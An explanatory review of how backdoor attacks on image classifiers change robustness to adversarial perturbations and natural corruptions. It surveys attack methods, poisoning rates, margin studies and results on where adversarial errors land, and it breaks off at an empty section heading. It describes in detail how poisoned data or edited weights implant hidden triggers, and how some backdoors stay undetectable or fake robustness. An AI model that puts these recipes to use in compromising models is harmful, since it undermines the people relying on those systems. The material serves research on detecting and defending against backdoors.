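# How backdoors change a model's robustness to adversarial examples and natural corruptions

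## What a backdoor is and how robustness is measured

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model works as its users expect. An attacker usually inserts the backdoor by tampering with the training data, and sometimes by editing the model's internal numbers, called weights. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) give the example of a face-recognition system that normally identifies people correctly but identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of black-framed glasses as the administrator. Some papers call backdoors Trojans.

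Even without a backdoor, a network can misclassify an image after tiny, carefully computed changes, or after ordinary noise, blur or fog. Implanting a backdoor alters the weights that determine how the model handles such inputs, so it could plausibly make the model more fragile, less fragile, or fragile to different changes. Determining which requires careful measurement.

### How poisoned data implants a backdoor

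Most of the experiments use image classifiers, networks that take an image and return one class from a fixed list. A common dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, belonging to one of ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck.

Suppose an attacker can alter the training set and wants the network to classify any image containing a trigger as "airplane", the target class. The attacker picks 5,000 training images from other classes, stamps the trigger, a white square of 3 by 3 pixels, in the lower right corner of each, and changes their labels to "airplane". The poisoning rate, the share of training images altered this way, is 10%. The victim then trains the network as usual.

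Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over all 50,000 images. From the 45,000 untouched images, the network learns what cats and trucks look like. The stamped images show cats and trucks labeled "airplane", and the only reliable clue to that label is the white square. The easiest way to fit both groups is to learn the ordinary classes and also a rule that the square means airplane. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, found traces of such a rule inside their networks. A digit classifier had first-layer filters that detected the trigger, and a traffic-sign classifier had three groups of neurons near its output that fired only when the trigger was present. Later work calls neurons like these backdoor neurons.

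Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. In the example, one would stamp the trigger on the 9,000 test images that are not airplanes and count how many the model classifies as airplanes. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack of this kind on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 10%. The backdoored model, a ResNet-18 (a small standard image network), reached an ASR of 97.30%. Its clean accuracy was 78.90%, compared with 79.04% without the backdoor, so checking accuracy would not reveal the attack.

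Clean models classified about 10% of the images with triggers as the target class. That is roughly the rate one would get by counting the tenth of the images that really belong to that class, so it is worth checking whether a paper excludes those images from its attack success rate (ASR).

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, put the definition formally. Write $\theta$ for a normal model, $\theta^*$ for the backdoored one, $x$ for an input with true class $y$, $x^*$ for the same input with the trigger added, and $y^*$ for the attacker's label. Then

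$$\theta^*(x)=\theta(x)=y, \qquad \theta^*(x^*)=y^*, \qquad \theta(x^*)=y.$$

Under the last condition, a normal model must still classify the triggered image correctly, so a sticker that hides the object and confuses every model is not a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also showed that an attacker can install a backdoor without touching the data. Their malicious code, placed in the part of the training software that computes the error, created poisoned examples during training.

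### The attacks that recur

Eight attacks turn up again and again in this literature, and they differ mainly in the trigger.

- BadNets is the attack of Gu and colleagues, with a fixed patch like the white square.
- Blend, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixes a whole picture $k$ faintly into the image, giving $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$; one of their pictures was Hello Kitty.
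- SIG, from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, adds a faint sinusoidal ripple across the image.
- TrojanNN starts from a finished network: Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning attack on neural networks*, worked backwards through the network to generate a trigger and then retrained it.
- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the image slightly with one fixed, smooth warp.
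- Input-Aware, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, uses a second network to draw a different trigger for each image.
- SSBA, from Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, hides a string of text in each image as faint noise.
- BPP, from Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, reduces the number of colours in the image and smooths over the result with dithering.

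Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark that implements all eight, classify them by what the attacker must control and what the trigger looks like:

| Attack | Attacker controls | Trigger visible | Area changed | Same pattern on every image | Labels of poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | data | yes | local | yes | changed |
| Blend | data | no | whole image | yes | changed |
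| SIG | data | no | whole image | yes | kept |
| TrojanNN | training | yes | local | yes | changed |
| WaNet | training | no | whole image | no | changed |
| Input-Aware | training | yes | local | no | changed |
| SSBA | data | no | whole image | no | changed |
| BPP | training | no | whole image | no | changed |

The last column separates dirty-label attacks, which relabel the poisoned images, from clean-label attacks, which leave the labels alone. SIG, the clean-label attack here, adds the ripple only to images that already belong to the target class, so a person inspecting the data finds nothing mislabelled. However, the network learns the ripple less strongly because it can recognise those images without it. Barni and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, using a brightness ramp instead of the ripple. For the target digit 4, the ASR was 23% when they altered a fifth of that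 digit's training images and 69% when they altered two fifths.

The poisoning rate can be measured within the target class or, as Li and colleagues define it, over the whole training set. In CIFAR-10, each class has 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, so a clean-label attack at an overall rate of 10% has to alter every training image of the target class. Barni and colleagues warn that if too large a share is altered, the network stops learning the real features of that class.

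Attacks also differ in which class they make the model predict. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered input is assigned to a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the true class and is typically the next class in the list, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5. Only all-to-one attacks, which are more common, have a single target class that the model's other errors could drift towards.

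The same attack can vary in strength between studies. Nguyen and Tran poisoned 10% of the images with full control of training, and report an ASR of 99.55% for WaNet on CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues poisoned the same share but fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 with an otherwise standard procedure, and got 60.29%.

### Adversarial examples and PGD

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, using knowledge of the model, so that the model misclassifies it. Formally, if a classifier $f$ gives the correct class $y$ for an image $x$, an adversarial example is $x+\delta$ with

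$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

$\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. A common budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker move each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. That is about 3% of the range, and people hardly notice it. One explanation for why such small changes fool networks is that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

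The standard way to find $\delta$ is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from the image, usually with a little random noise added, and repeats the update

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows which direction to change each colour value to raise the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign and moves every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then pulls back any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or outside the valid range. With a step of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, four steps in one direction take a value from its original to the limit, and further steps can only adjust the perturbation within that limit.

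This untargeted attack pushes the image away from its true class and succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack aims to make the model predict one chosen class $y_t$, so it replaces $y$ with $y_t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for $y_t$. For a backdoored model, the natural choice of $y_t$ is the backdoor's target class.

Adversarial perturbations and triggers can have the same effect, but Gao and colleagues describe how they differ. The attacker can choose any trigger and train the model to respond to it, while a perturbation has to exploit what the model has already learned and usually works for only one image. Some perturbations work on almost any image, and Gao and colleagues compare these to a "ghost" backdoor that is present even in a clean model.

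Backdoor triggers also differ from adversarial perturbations in size, though the difference varies by attack. A white patch can move a dark pixel across the entire range, far outside a budget of 8/255. Blend at a ratio of 10% can shift a value by up to about 25/255. BPP at its default setting rounds each colour value to one of 32 levels, which moves it by about 4/255 at most before dithering. PGD at 8/255 therefore cannot reproduce a BadNets patch, so if it activates a BadNets backdoor, it does so with a different pattern.

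Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated budget. It is an upper estimate, since a better attack might fool the model on more images, and it is hard to interpret without the budget and the number of steps. The backdoor literature also uses the term in an unrelated sense. Wu and colleagues define it as the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. By that measure, a model with an ASR of 97% cannot score above 3%, however well it resists PGD.

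### Natural corruptions

Natural corruptions are forms of image degradation, such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog, snow and heavy compression, that nobody designs against a particular model. The usual benchmark for small images is CIFAR-10-C, which consists of the CIFAR-10 test images under 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Researchers run the model on all 75 versions and average its accuracy. The average can hide large differences between corruptions, since a network may be accurate on foggy images and inaccurate on noisy ones.

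Measuring a backdoored model's robustness to corruption requires both its accuracy on corrupted images without the trigger and its ASR on corrupted images with the trigger. The ASR measures how well the trigger still works despite the corruption. Both are needed because fog, for example, could reduce a model's accuracy without disabling its backdoor, or the reverse.

### Three questions, and what to compare with

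Claims that a backdoor "reduces robustness" tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether small perturbations fool the model more often. The second is whether the resulting errors go to one class, and whether that class is the backdoor's target. The third is whether the model fails more often on corrupted images that were not designed to fool it.

A backdoor can change which errors a model makes under attack without changing how many it makes. In an invented example, two models each have a robust accuracy of 40% on 10,000 test images, so each makes 6,000 errors under attack. The clean model mislabels 700 images as airplanes and the backdoored model mislabels 4,000, so the backdoor has redirected most of the second model's errors. Neither robust accuracy nor the airplane count measures robustness to natural corruptions such as fog.

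Each question needs a clean model for comparison. Ordinary networks are so weak against PGD that robust accuracy at 8/255 is often close to zero with or without a backdoor, so a low score for a backdoored model does not by itself show that the backdoor had an effect. If both models score near zero, the experimenter needs a smaller perturbation budget to tell them apart. Networks also do not spread their errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, which would put 11% in each. A clean model already mistakes many cats for dogs, so if "dog" is the target class, a high share of errors there may have nothing to do with the backdoor. Every model loses accuracy on the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C, and only the loss beyond the clean model's could come from the backdoor.

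The clean model used for comparison also has to match the backdoored model in more than architecture. Wang and colleagues report 94.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a clean PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, and 94.15% for the same network with a WaNet backdoor. Wu and colleagues report 93.65% for a clean network of the same design. Comparing the backdoored figure from the first paper with the clean figure from the second would wrongly suggest that the backdoor improved accuracy.

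Some attacks change the training data in ways beyond adding the backdoor, so matching the architecture and training schedule does not always isolate the backdoor's effect. In WaNet training, 10% of the images carry the attacker's warp and the false label, and a further 20% carry a randomly disturbed warp and their true label. Nguyen and Tran added the randomly warped images to stop the network from relying on pixel-level artefacts of the warp. Their Input-Aware attack similarly trains the network on images with another image's trigger and the correct label. Wang and colleagues go further in BPP by running PGD towards the target class during training and using the results as negative examples, so that the network learns to ignore such perturbations and respond to the real trigger.

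Training on randomly warped images or PGD examples could change robustness with no backdoor involved. For example, CIFAR-10-C includes an elastic distortion, and a network trained on thousands of randomly warped images may well handle it better. The fair comparison for a WaNet model is a clean model also trained on random warps, and the fair comparison for a BPP model is a clean model also trained on PGD examples.

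A difference of one or two percentage points in robust accuracy between one backdoored model and one clean model could be due to chance, and ruling that out takes several models of each kind. Wu and colleagues note that the ASR often fluctuates widely when researchers repeat an attack with a different random choice of images to poison, and they found that this choice matters most at low poisoning rates.

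## Whether a backdoor makes a model easier to fool

Ordinary networks already score close to zero under PGD at 8/255, so this test cannot show any further loss of robustness from a backdoor. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) deals with the same floor effect in a study of poisoning meant to lower robustness. It concentrates on models trained with a defence, because undefended models fail under attack even when trained on clean data.

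A smaller budget, such as 1/255, can help, and so can a weaker attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every colour value by the full budget in a single step, so the model still classifies more images correctly. However, a model can withstand a single step just because the gradient at the starting point was misleading, so it is safer to take many steps within a small budget. The experimenter can also drop the fixed budget, search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image, and compare the median perturbation sizes.

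In an invented example with five images, these are the smallest successful perturbations, in units of 1/255:

| Model | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Backdoored | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 1.3 |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, both models fail on all five images, so they look equally weak. At 1/255, the clean model still classifies four of the five correctly and the backdoored model three, so their robust accuracies are 80% and 60%, respectively. The medians show the same gap and don't depend on the choice of budget.

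### Margins of clean and backdoored models

In *Odyssey*, Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) made this kind of comparison on a large scale. They trained 3,460 models, about half of them clean, on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). The backdoored models had poisoning rates of 15 to 20%. They also measured traffic-sign classifiers from a backdoor-detection contest run by NIST, the US standards institute.

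Finding the exact smallest perturbation for a neural network is too hard, so they estimated it with a method called DeepFool. DeepFool replaces the network near the image with a linear approximation, makes the shortest move to the nearest class boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the predicted class changes. The straight-line length of the whole move is the image's margin. The average margins were:

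| Dataset | Clean | All-to-one | All-to-all | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST traffic signs | 5.73 | 3.44 | – | – |
| MNIST | 1.06 | 0.846 | 0.896 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.894 | 0.974 | 0.973 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.269 | 0.243 | 0.285 | 0.270 |

Models with all-to-one backdoors had smaller margins than clean models on all four datasets, by between 3% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on the traffic signs. Models with all-to-all backdoors had margins about 6% larger than clean models on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST. Edraki and colleagues suggest that an all-to-one backdoor forces the network to extend the target class's region into areas that belong to other classes, while the triggered images of an all-to-all attack act as a mild regulariser that smooths the boundary.

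The small differences deserve some caution because the averages pool several architectures and have no measure of spread. Edraki and colleagues also describe adding background noise to the images to keep their backdoors from firing by accident. Training on noise tends to increase margins by itself, so a fair comparison needs clean models trained with the same noise.

A margin measures how far an image has to move, in the direction that works best for that image, to change the model's prediction. Margins can miss another weakness of backdoored models, which is that a single perturbation may fool them on many images. Edraki and colleagues built a detector that tests for this. It combines the DeepFool directions of a small batch of images into one perturbation, scales it to a fixed length, and adds it to all the other images. If the model then gets at least half of them wrong, the detector calls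 it backdoored. The detector was right on 98.7% of the CIFAR-10 models. It caught 99.4% of the all-to-all models, whose margins were larger than the clean models'. These models were therefore slightly harder to fool than clean models with a perturbation made for one image, but easier to fool with a shared one. The shared perturbation was large, though, at roughly ten times the average margin.

*TOP* (2021) similarly reports that perturbations computed for one image fool poisoned models on other images more readily than they fool clean models. Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, hypothesised that a single pattern applied to many images can fool backdoored models with less total perturbation. They divided the size of the pattern by the share of images it fooled and gave this "attack difficulty" to a detector, whose accuracy on 200 traffic-sign models rose from 85.0% to 92.5%.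 This improvement supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because the detector could also have improved if backdoored models needed more perturbation.

A backdoored model can be harder to fool on images that carry the trigger, even if it is easier to fool on all other images. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which PGD needed many more steps to change the label of a triggered image than of a clean one. Its own experiments, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, therefore used 15 steps for triggered images and 5 for clean ones.

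### Backdoors made by editing weights

If poisoning makes models fragile, a backdoor made without poisoning might not have that effect. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) built such backdoors by directly changing the weights of trained networks. They looked for neurons that could be removed without reducing accuracy, amplified those neurons' response to the trigger, and connected them to the target class. The edited models had an attack success rate of at least 96% and lost less than 3% in accuracy.

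For the comparison they trained 20 clean models per dataset with different random seeds, then backdoored ten by poisoning and ten by editing. They attacked every model with ten steps of PGD on the whole test set. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each cell below gives robust accuracy for the poisoned models first and the edited models second:

| Network | Dataset | Square trigger | Checkerboard trigger | Random trigger |
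|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 82% / 88% | 82% / 90% | – |
| Fully connected | SVHN | 13% / 39% | 13% / 38% | 13% / 37% |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 17% / 38% | 17% / 37% | 17% / 38% |
| Convolutional | SVHN | – | 7% / 11% | 7% / 14% |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | – | 15% / 62% | 15% / 61% |

The edited models did better than the poisoned ones in every comparison, by 4 to 47 percentage points. Hong and colleagues saw the same tendency with FGSM. They argue that poisoning teaches the network a strong link between the trigger and the target class, which an optimiser like PGD finds easily, and that editing creates a much narrower weakness.

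The table has no column for the clean models, and the account of the experiment does not give the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network scored 15% when poisoned and 62% when edited. Either poisoning lowered the score from a clean 62%, or editing raised it from a clean 15%. The second reading looks more likely, since 15% is unremarkable for an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 62% is strange. The poisoned scores also barely change with the trigger, which would be expected if they were the networks' ordinary scores.

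The high scores of the edited models may partly reflect a failure of PGD. To protect the backdoor from later training, Hong and colleagues set the edited neurons to output almost nothing on ordinary images, so that no gradient passes through them. PGD relies on gradients, so it can miss perturbations that would work through these neurons. Enlarged weights can also push the output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes. One could check for this failure by computing perturbations on the unedited network and trying them on the edited one. The experiment is weak evidence that poisoning causes fragility, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn that the scores could give a victim a false sense of security.

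### Why wrong labels can create weak spots

In theory, poisoning could make a model easier to fool. Large networks often fit every training label, including the wrong ones that dirty-label attacks introduce, and can do so with little loss of test accuracy. This is called benign overfitting. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can leave a network vulnerable to adversarial examples.

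Suppose the data fall into $k$ small clusters of radius $\rho$, each containing images of one true class and at least a share $p$ of all the data. Someone draws $m$ training images and gives each a wrong label with probability $\eta$. The chance that a particular cluster receives no mislabelled image is

$$(1-\eta p)^m \le e^{-\eta p m}.$$

The chance that any of the $k$ clusters is missed is therefore at most $k e^{-\eta p m}$, which is below $\delta$ once

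$$m \ge \frac{1}{\eta p}\ln\frac{k}{\delta}.$$

From then on, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every cluster contains a mislabelled training image, and a network that fits the training set misclassifies that image. Two images in the same cluster are at most $2\rho$ apart, so an attacker with a budget of $2\rho$ can move any image in the clusters onto one the network misclassifies. With 100 clusters that each hold 1% of the data and $\delta=5\%$, reaching this point takes about 76,000 training images if 1% of labels are wrong, and about 7,600 if 10% are.

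Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to one image of a 0 and one of a 1, flipped some of the labels and trained a network. When the noise was strong enough for the network to tell the examples apart and memorise the flipped labels, errors under PGD attack rose sharply, in some cases while ordinary test error stayed near zero. When the noise was too weak for this, the network ignored the flipped labels and stayed robust. The adversarial examples also clustered around the mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation, and far fewer attacks succeeded early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels. Wrong labels in the data therefore reduce robustness only when the network fits them.

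Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption about clusters. They proved that for any bounded region of inputs, a classifier that fits enough randomly mislabelled data must be vulnerable on at least a quarter of the data in that region. The amount of data required grows with the number of small balls needed to cover the region. For MNIST with a budget of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, it is more than $10^{784}$ images, yet real networks become vulnerable with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal also showed that the guarantee can't be made much better without further assumptions, because on some data a classifier can fit an enormous number of wrong labels and remain robust. The damage seen in practice must therefore depend on how networks fit wrong labels as well as on how many there are. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting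 for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adds that fitting noise can make adversarial risk very large even when the true function is itself robust.

The kind of mislabelling also affects robustness. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, about 9% of them wrong. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the correct labels, while the same rate of random errors clearly reduced robustness. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which lie far from most others, so a wrong label there makes few other images vulnerable.

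### Whether the argument carries over to triggers

A dirty-label attack with a 10% poisoning rate makes 10% of the training labels wrong. Random errors at that rate would do serious damage, but these errors are all on images that carry the trigger. If the trigger is a white patch in the corner, it changes dark pixels by far more than the 8/255 perturbation budget, so an ordinary image with dark pixels in that corner has no poisoned training image within the budget. Visible triggers like this keep the mislabeled images further from ordinary data than the odd images that human annotators get wrong. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect the model to become easier to fool on ordinary images.

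The network also doesn't have to memorise thousands of separate exceptions, because one rule based on the shared trigger covers them all. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, the vulnerability came from memorising. The argument does not apply to a clean-label attack such as SIG, where no label is wrong.

Faint triggers are different, because adding a trigger that changes no colour value by more than 8/255 is already an adversarial perturbation within the budget. If such a trigger has an ASR of 97%, the model's robust accuracy is at most 3% on images outside the target class. PGD may miss that perturbation and so overestimate robust accuracy. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) presents an attack called Grond whose trigger is a special kind of adversarial perturbation. The paper compares the robust accuracy of its backdoored CIFAR-10 models before and after adversarial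 training, which measures the effect of that defence but not of the backdoor.

For visible triggers, harm to ordinary images has to come from the way the network generalises the rule. Paleka and Sanyal show how that could happen with an example in which the data lie on a line and the classifier has to fit a few mislabelled points. One type of classifier gives the wrong label only in a tiny interval around each mislabelled point and stays robust. Another surrounds each mislabelled point with a T-shaped region, narrow on the line and wide just above it. It makes the same predictions on almost all the data, but a small upward shift moves every point under the bar of the T into the wrong class. A backdoor rule could be similarly narrow among ordinary images and wide in directions in which ordinary images never vary. Whether it is depends on the network, the trigger and the training, which would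 fit the mixed margins that Edraki and colleagues found.

A sharper test would compare models trained on clean data, models trained with a trigger and wrong labels, and models trained with the same number of wrong labels on the same images but no trigger. If only the third group did worse than the clean group, the trigger would be protecting ordinary images from the effects of the wrong labels.

### Attacks aimed at robustness itself

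An attacker can make a model fragile without using a trigger. Paleka and Sanyal proved that mislabelling random training points is nearly as harmful as mislabelling the worst possible choice of points. Given twice the perturbation budget and a somewhat larger training set, random mislabelling guarantees at least half the adversarial risk of the worst choice. In Tao and colleagues' stability attack, the attacker leaves the labels correct but shifts every training image slightly towards its true class, which strengthens the non-robust features.

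The attack targets adversarial training, a defence that trains the model on adversarial examples. Suppose a non-robust feature has an average strength of $\eta$ and the attacker raises it to $\eta+\varepsilon$. Adversarial training with budget $\varepsilon$ cancels only the added $\varepsilon$, so the feature still looks useful and the model learns to rely on it. On unaltered test images the feature has only its original strength, so a perturbation larger than $\eta$ reverses it. In a simple statistical model with many such features, Tao and colleagues proved that robust accuracy can fall from above 99% to below 1%. They also proved that training with a budget of $2\varepsilon$ is always enough to restore protection at $\varepsilon$, and found that budgets of $1.5\varepsilon$ to $1.75\varepsilon$ worked best in practice.

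Other attacks combine a backdoor with adversarial perturbation. *TROJANZOO*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences by Pang, Zhang and colleagues, includes one from *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2020) that adjusts the trigger and the model together. Ordinary poisoning fixes the trigger and changes only the model, while an adversarial example changes only the input. Pang and colleagues found that adjusting both, so that each contributes to the attack, made attacks more effective and harder to detect.

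*A Synergetic Attack against Neural Network Classifiers combining Backdoor and Adversarial Examples*, by Liu, Khalil and colleagues, presents AdvTrojan, a backdoor that makes a model vulnerable to adversarial examples only when a trigger is present. Without the trigger, the model resists adversarial perturbations as an adversarially trained model does. The trigger alone does not change the model's answer, but it makes the model as vulnerable as an ordinary network, so a small added perturbation can fool it. The attack's success rate was close to 100% in most experiments. A buyer who measured robust accuracy on images without the trigger would conclude that the model was safer than a clean, undefended one, an effect Liu and colleagues call "fake robustness".

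*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, in theory, a malicious trainer can start from a training method guaranteed to produce a model with no adversarial examples and return a backdoored model that looks exactly like that method's output. Anyone with a secret key can then make the model misclassify any input by changing it slightly. A high score under PGD therefore reflects only the model's robustness to attackers without the key.

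## How often adversarial examples land in the backdoor's target class

The objective of an untargeted attack doesn't favour the backdoor's target class. If an unusual share of a backdoored model's errors under attack still fall in that class, a defender could use ordinary adversarial examples to detect the backdoor and identify its target class. Several studies have measured this, with conflicting results.

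The baseline is an even spread of errors across the wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 puts 11% of the errors in each. As a share of all test images, the target class receives 10%, because images that already belong to it cannot be misclassified into it. An even spread gives each class about 1% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with 100 classes, and 0.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

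### Networks that favour the target class

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2023) reported in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via Connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* that the adversarial examples of a backdoored network behave much like images carrying the trigger. In an extended version of that work, *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran an untargeted attack on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images against a backdoored network whose target class was airplane (class 0). The network classified more than 40% of the perturbed images as airplanes, about four times an even share among the ten classes. A clean network spread its errors almost evenly over the classes.

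The near-even spread for the clean network is consistent with clean networks mistaking cats for dogs far more often than for trucks. If cats are mostly misclassified as dogs and dogs as cats, and airplanes and ships are confused with each other in the same way, every class receives a similar total even though each image is much more likely to be mistaken for one particular class than for any other.

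Niu and colleagues then used the WaNet attack to make each of the ten classes the target in turn. Each time, the new target received the most adversarial examples. This is the best control in any of these studies, because a class that received the most adversarial examples for reasons unrelated to the backdoor would have continued to do so when the target changed.

The same pattern appeared with the Blend and SIG attacks, on German traffic signs, and on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. It also appeared in all-to-all attacks, where each class's target is the next class in order, so that in CIFAR-10 automobiles become birds and horses become ships. Clean networks seldom make those mistakes, so ordinary confusion between similar classes cannot explain the result.

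The choice of attack made little difference either, as the bias appeared with both PGD and C&W. Because C&W searches for the smallest perturbation that works, landing in the target class suggests that the target's boundary is among the closest to the image. This fits Edraki and colleagues' suggestion that an all-to-one backdoor extends the target class's region into areas belonging to other classes. Niu and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear classifier, that the adversarial perturbation partly lines up with the trigger.

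The 2023 and 2024 papers come from overlapping teams, so they count as one line of evidence. Hong and colleagues independently found the same bias in 2021. They attacked poisoned and hand-edited models with PGD and counted how many misclassified images were assigned to each class, averaging the counts within each group of models. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned models assigned a disproportionate share of these images to the target class. The hand-edited models showed no such bias, even though their backdoors also worked.

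A working backdoor therefore does not have to draw adversarial examples into its target class, and that effect seems to come from training on poisoned data. Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. The edited neurons block gradients on ordinary images, so PGD may have missed adversarial examples in the target class. The two groups of models also made very different numbers of errors. With a checkerboard trigger, PGD fooled the poisoned convolutional CIFAR-10 models on 85% of the test images and the edited ones on only 38%, presumably the images that were easier to misclassify.

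### Counts from vision transformers

Two studies from March 2026 complicate these results. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin and colleagues studied vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and let the patches exchange information, whereas convolutional networks slide small filters over the image. They downloaded backdoored transformers from the BackdoorBench collection and ran five steps of PGD at 8/255 on 3,200 ordinary images per model. The backdoor's target class was always class 0.

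Their appendix lists how many of the 3,200 images each model then assigned to the target class. Converted to percentages, the counts for poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10% are:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | about 10 | about 1 | about 0.5 |
| BadNets | 14.2 / 14.8 / 19.6 | 0.6 / 5.5 / 7.6 | – |
| Blend | 21.0 / 18.3 / 19.5 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.2 | – |
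| TrojanNN | 18.3 / 19.9 / 17.8 | 0.6 / 0.8 / 0.7 | 4.2 / 2.9 / 3.1 |
| Input-Aware | – | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0 | – |
| SSBA | 16.8 / 17.0 / 15.9 | 0.2 / 0.03 / 0.06 | 3.9 / 3.8 / 69.5 |
| WaNet | 11.4 / 34.7 / 37.6 | 1.9 / 1.9 / 4.0 | 4.7 / 8.0 / 4.6 |
| BPP | 32.2 / 59.3 / 20.5 | 28.9 / 31.2 / 41.5 | – |

With 3,200 images, random variation in which images were chosen changes these figures by only about one percentage point. Each figure comes from a single model, so we can't estimate from them how much the results would vary between training runs.

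All 18 CIFAR-10 models exceed the even share, which is consistent with Niu and colleagues' claim, but 13 of them fall between 14% and 21%, almost regardless of the trigger or the poisoning rate. If the backdoor caused the excess, a tenfold increase in poisoned images should make some difference, and for Blend, TrojanNN and SSBA it makes none. A simpler explanation is that these transformers often misclassify images as airplanes even without a backdoor. Counts for clean transformers would show whether this is true, but Karayalçin and colleagues don't report any. Only WaNet at the two higher poisoning rates (35% and 38%) and BPP at the two lower rates (32% and 59%) have clearly higher shares than the rest.

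On CIFAR-100, adversarial examples appear to land in class 0 less often than they tend to land in other classes. With Blend, TrojanNN, Input-Aware and SSBA, class 0 receives less than an even share (32 of the 3,200 images) at every poisoning rate. With Blend, 7 images land there at each rate, although its trigger works on more than 99% of images at a 5% rate. But with BPP, 1,327 images land there at the highest rate, over 40 times the even share.

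BadNets on CIFAR-100 gives the best evidence in the table that a backdoor with a visible trigger can cause more adversarial examples to land in its target class. As the poisoning rate rises, the attack success rate increases from 39.5% to 78.7% and then 85.8%, and the share of adversarial examples in the target class increases from 0.6% to 5.5% and then 7.6%. A general tendency for adversarial examples to land in class 0, the target, would not change with the strength of the backdoor. However, Karayalçin and colleagues note that other classes received similar shares in the BadNets and WaNet models at higher poisoning rates. A defender therefore could not tell from these histograms which class was the backdoor's target.

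On Tiny-ImageNet, seven of the nine models classify between 2.9% and 4.7% of adversarial images as class 0. This is six to nine times the even share, but the rates are again so similar across attacks that the class itself is the likely cause. SSBA is the exception. The model with a 5% poisoning rate put 123 images in the target class and the model with a 10% rate put 2,224 there, although the trigger worked more than 90% of the time in both. This difference suggests that where adversarial examples land depends on details of training that the attack success rate does not capture.

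### Networks that avoid the target class

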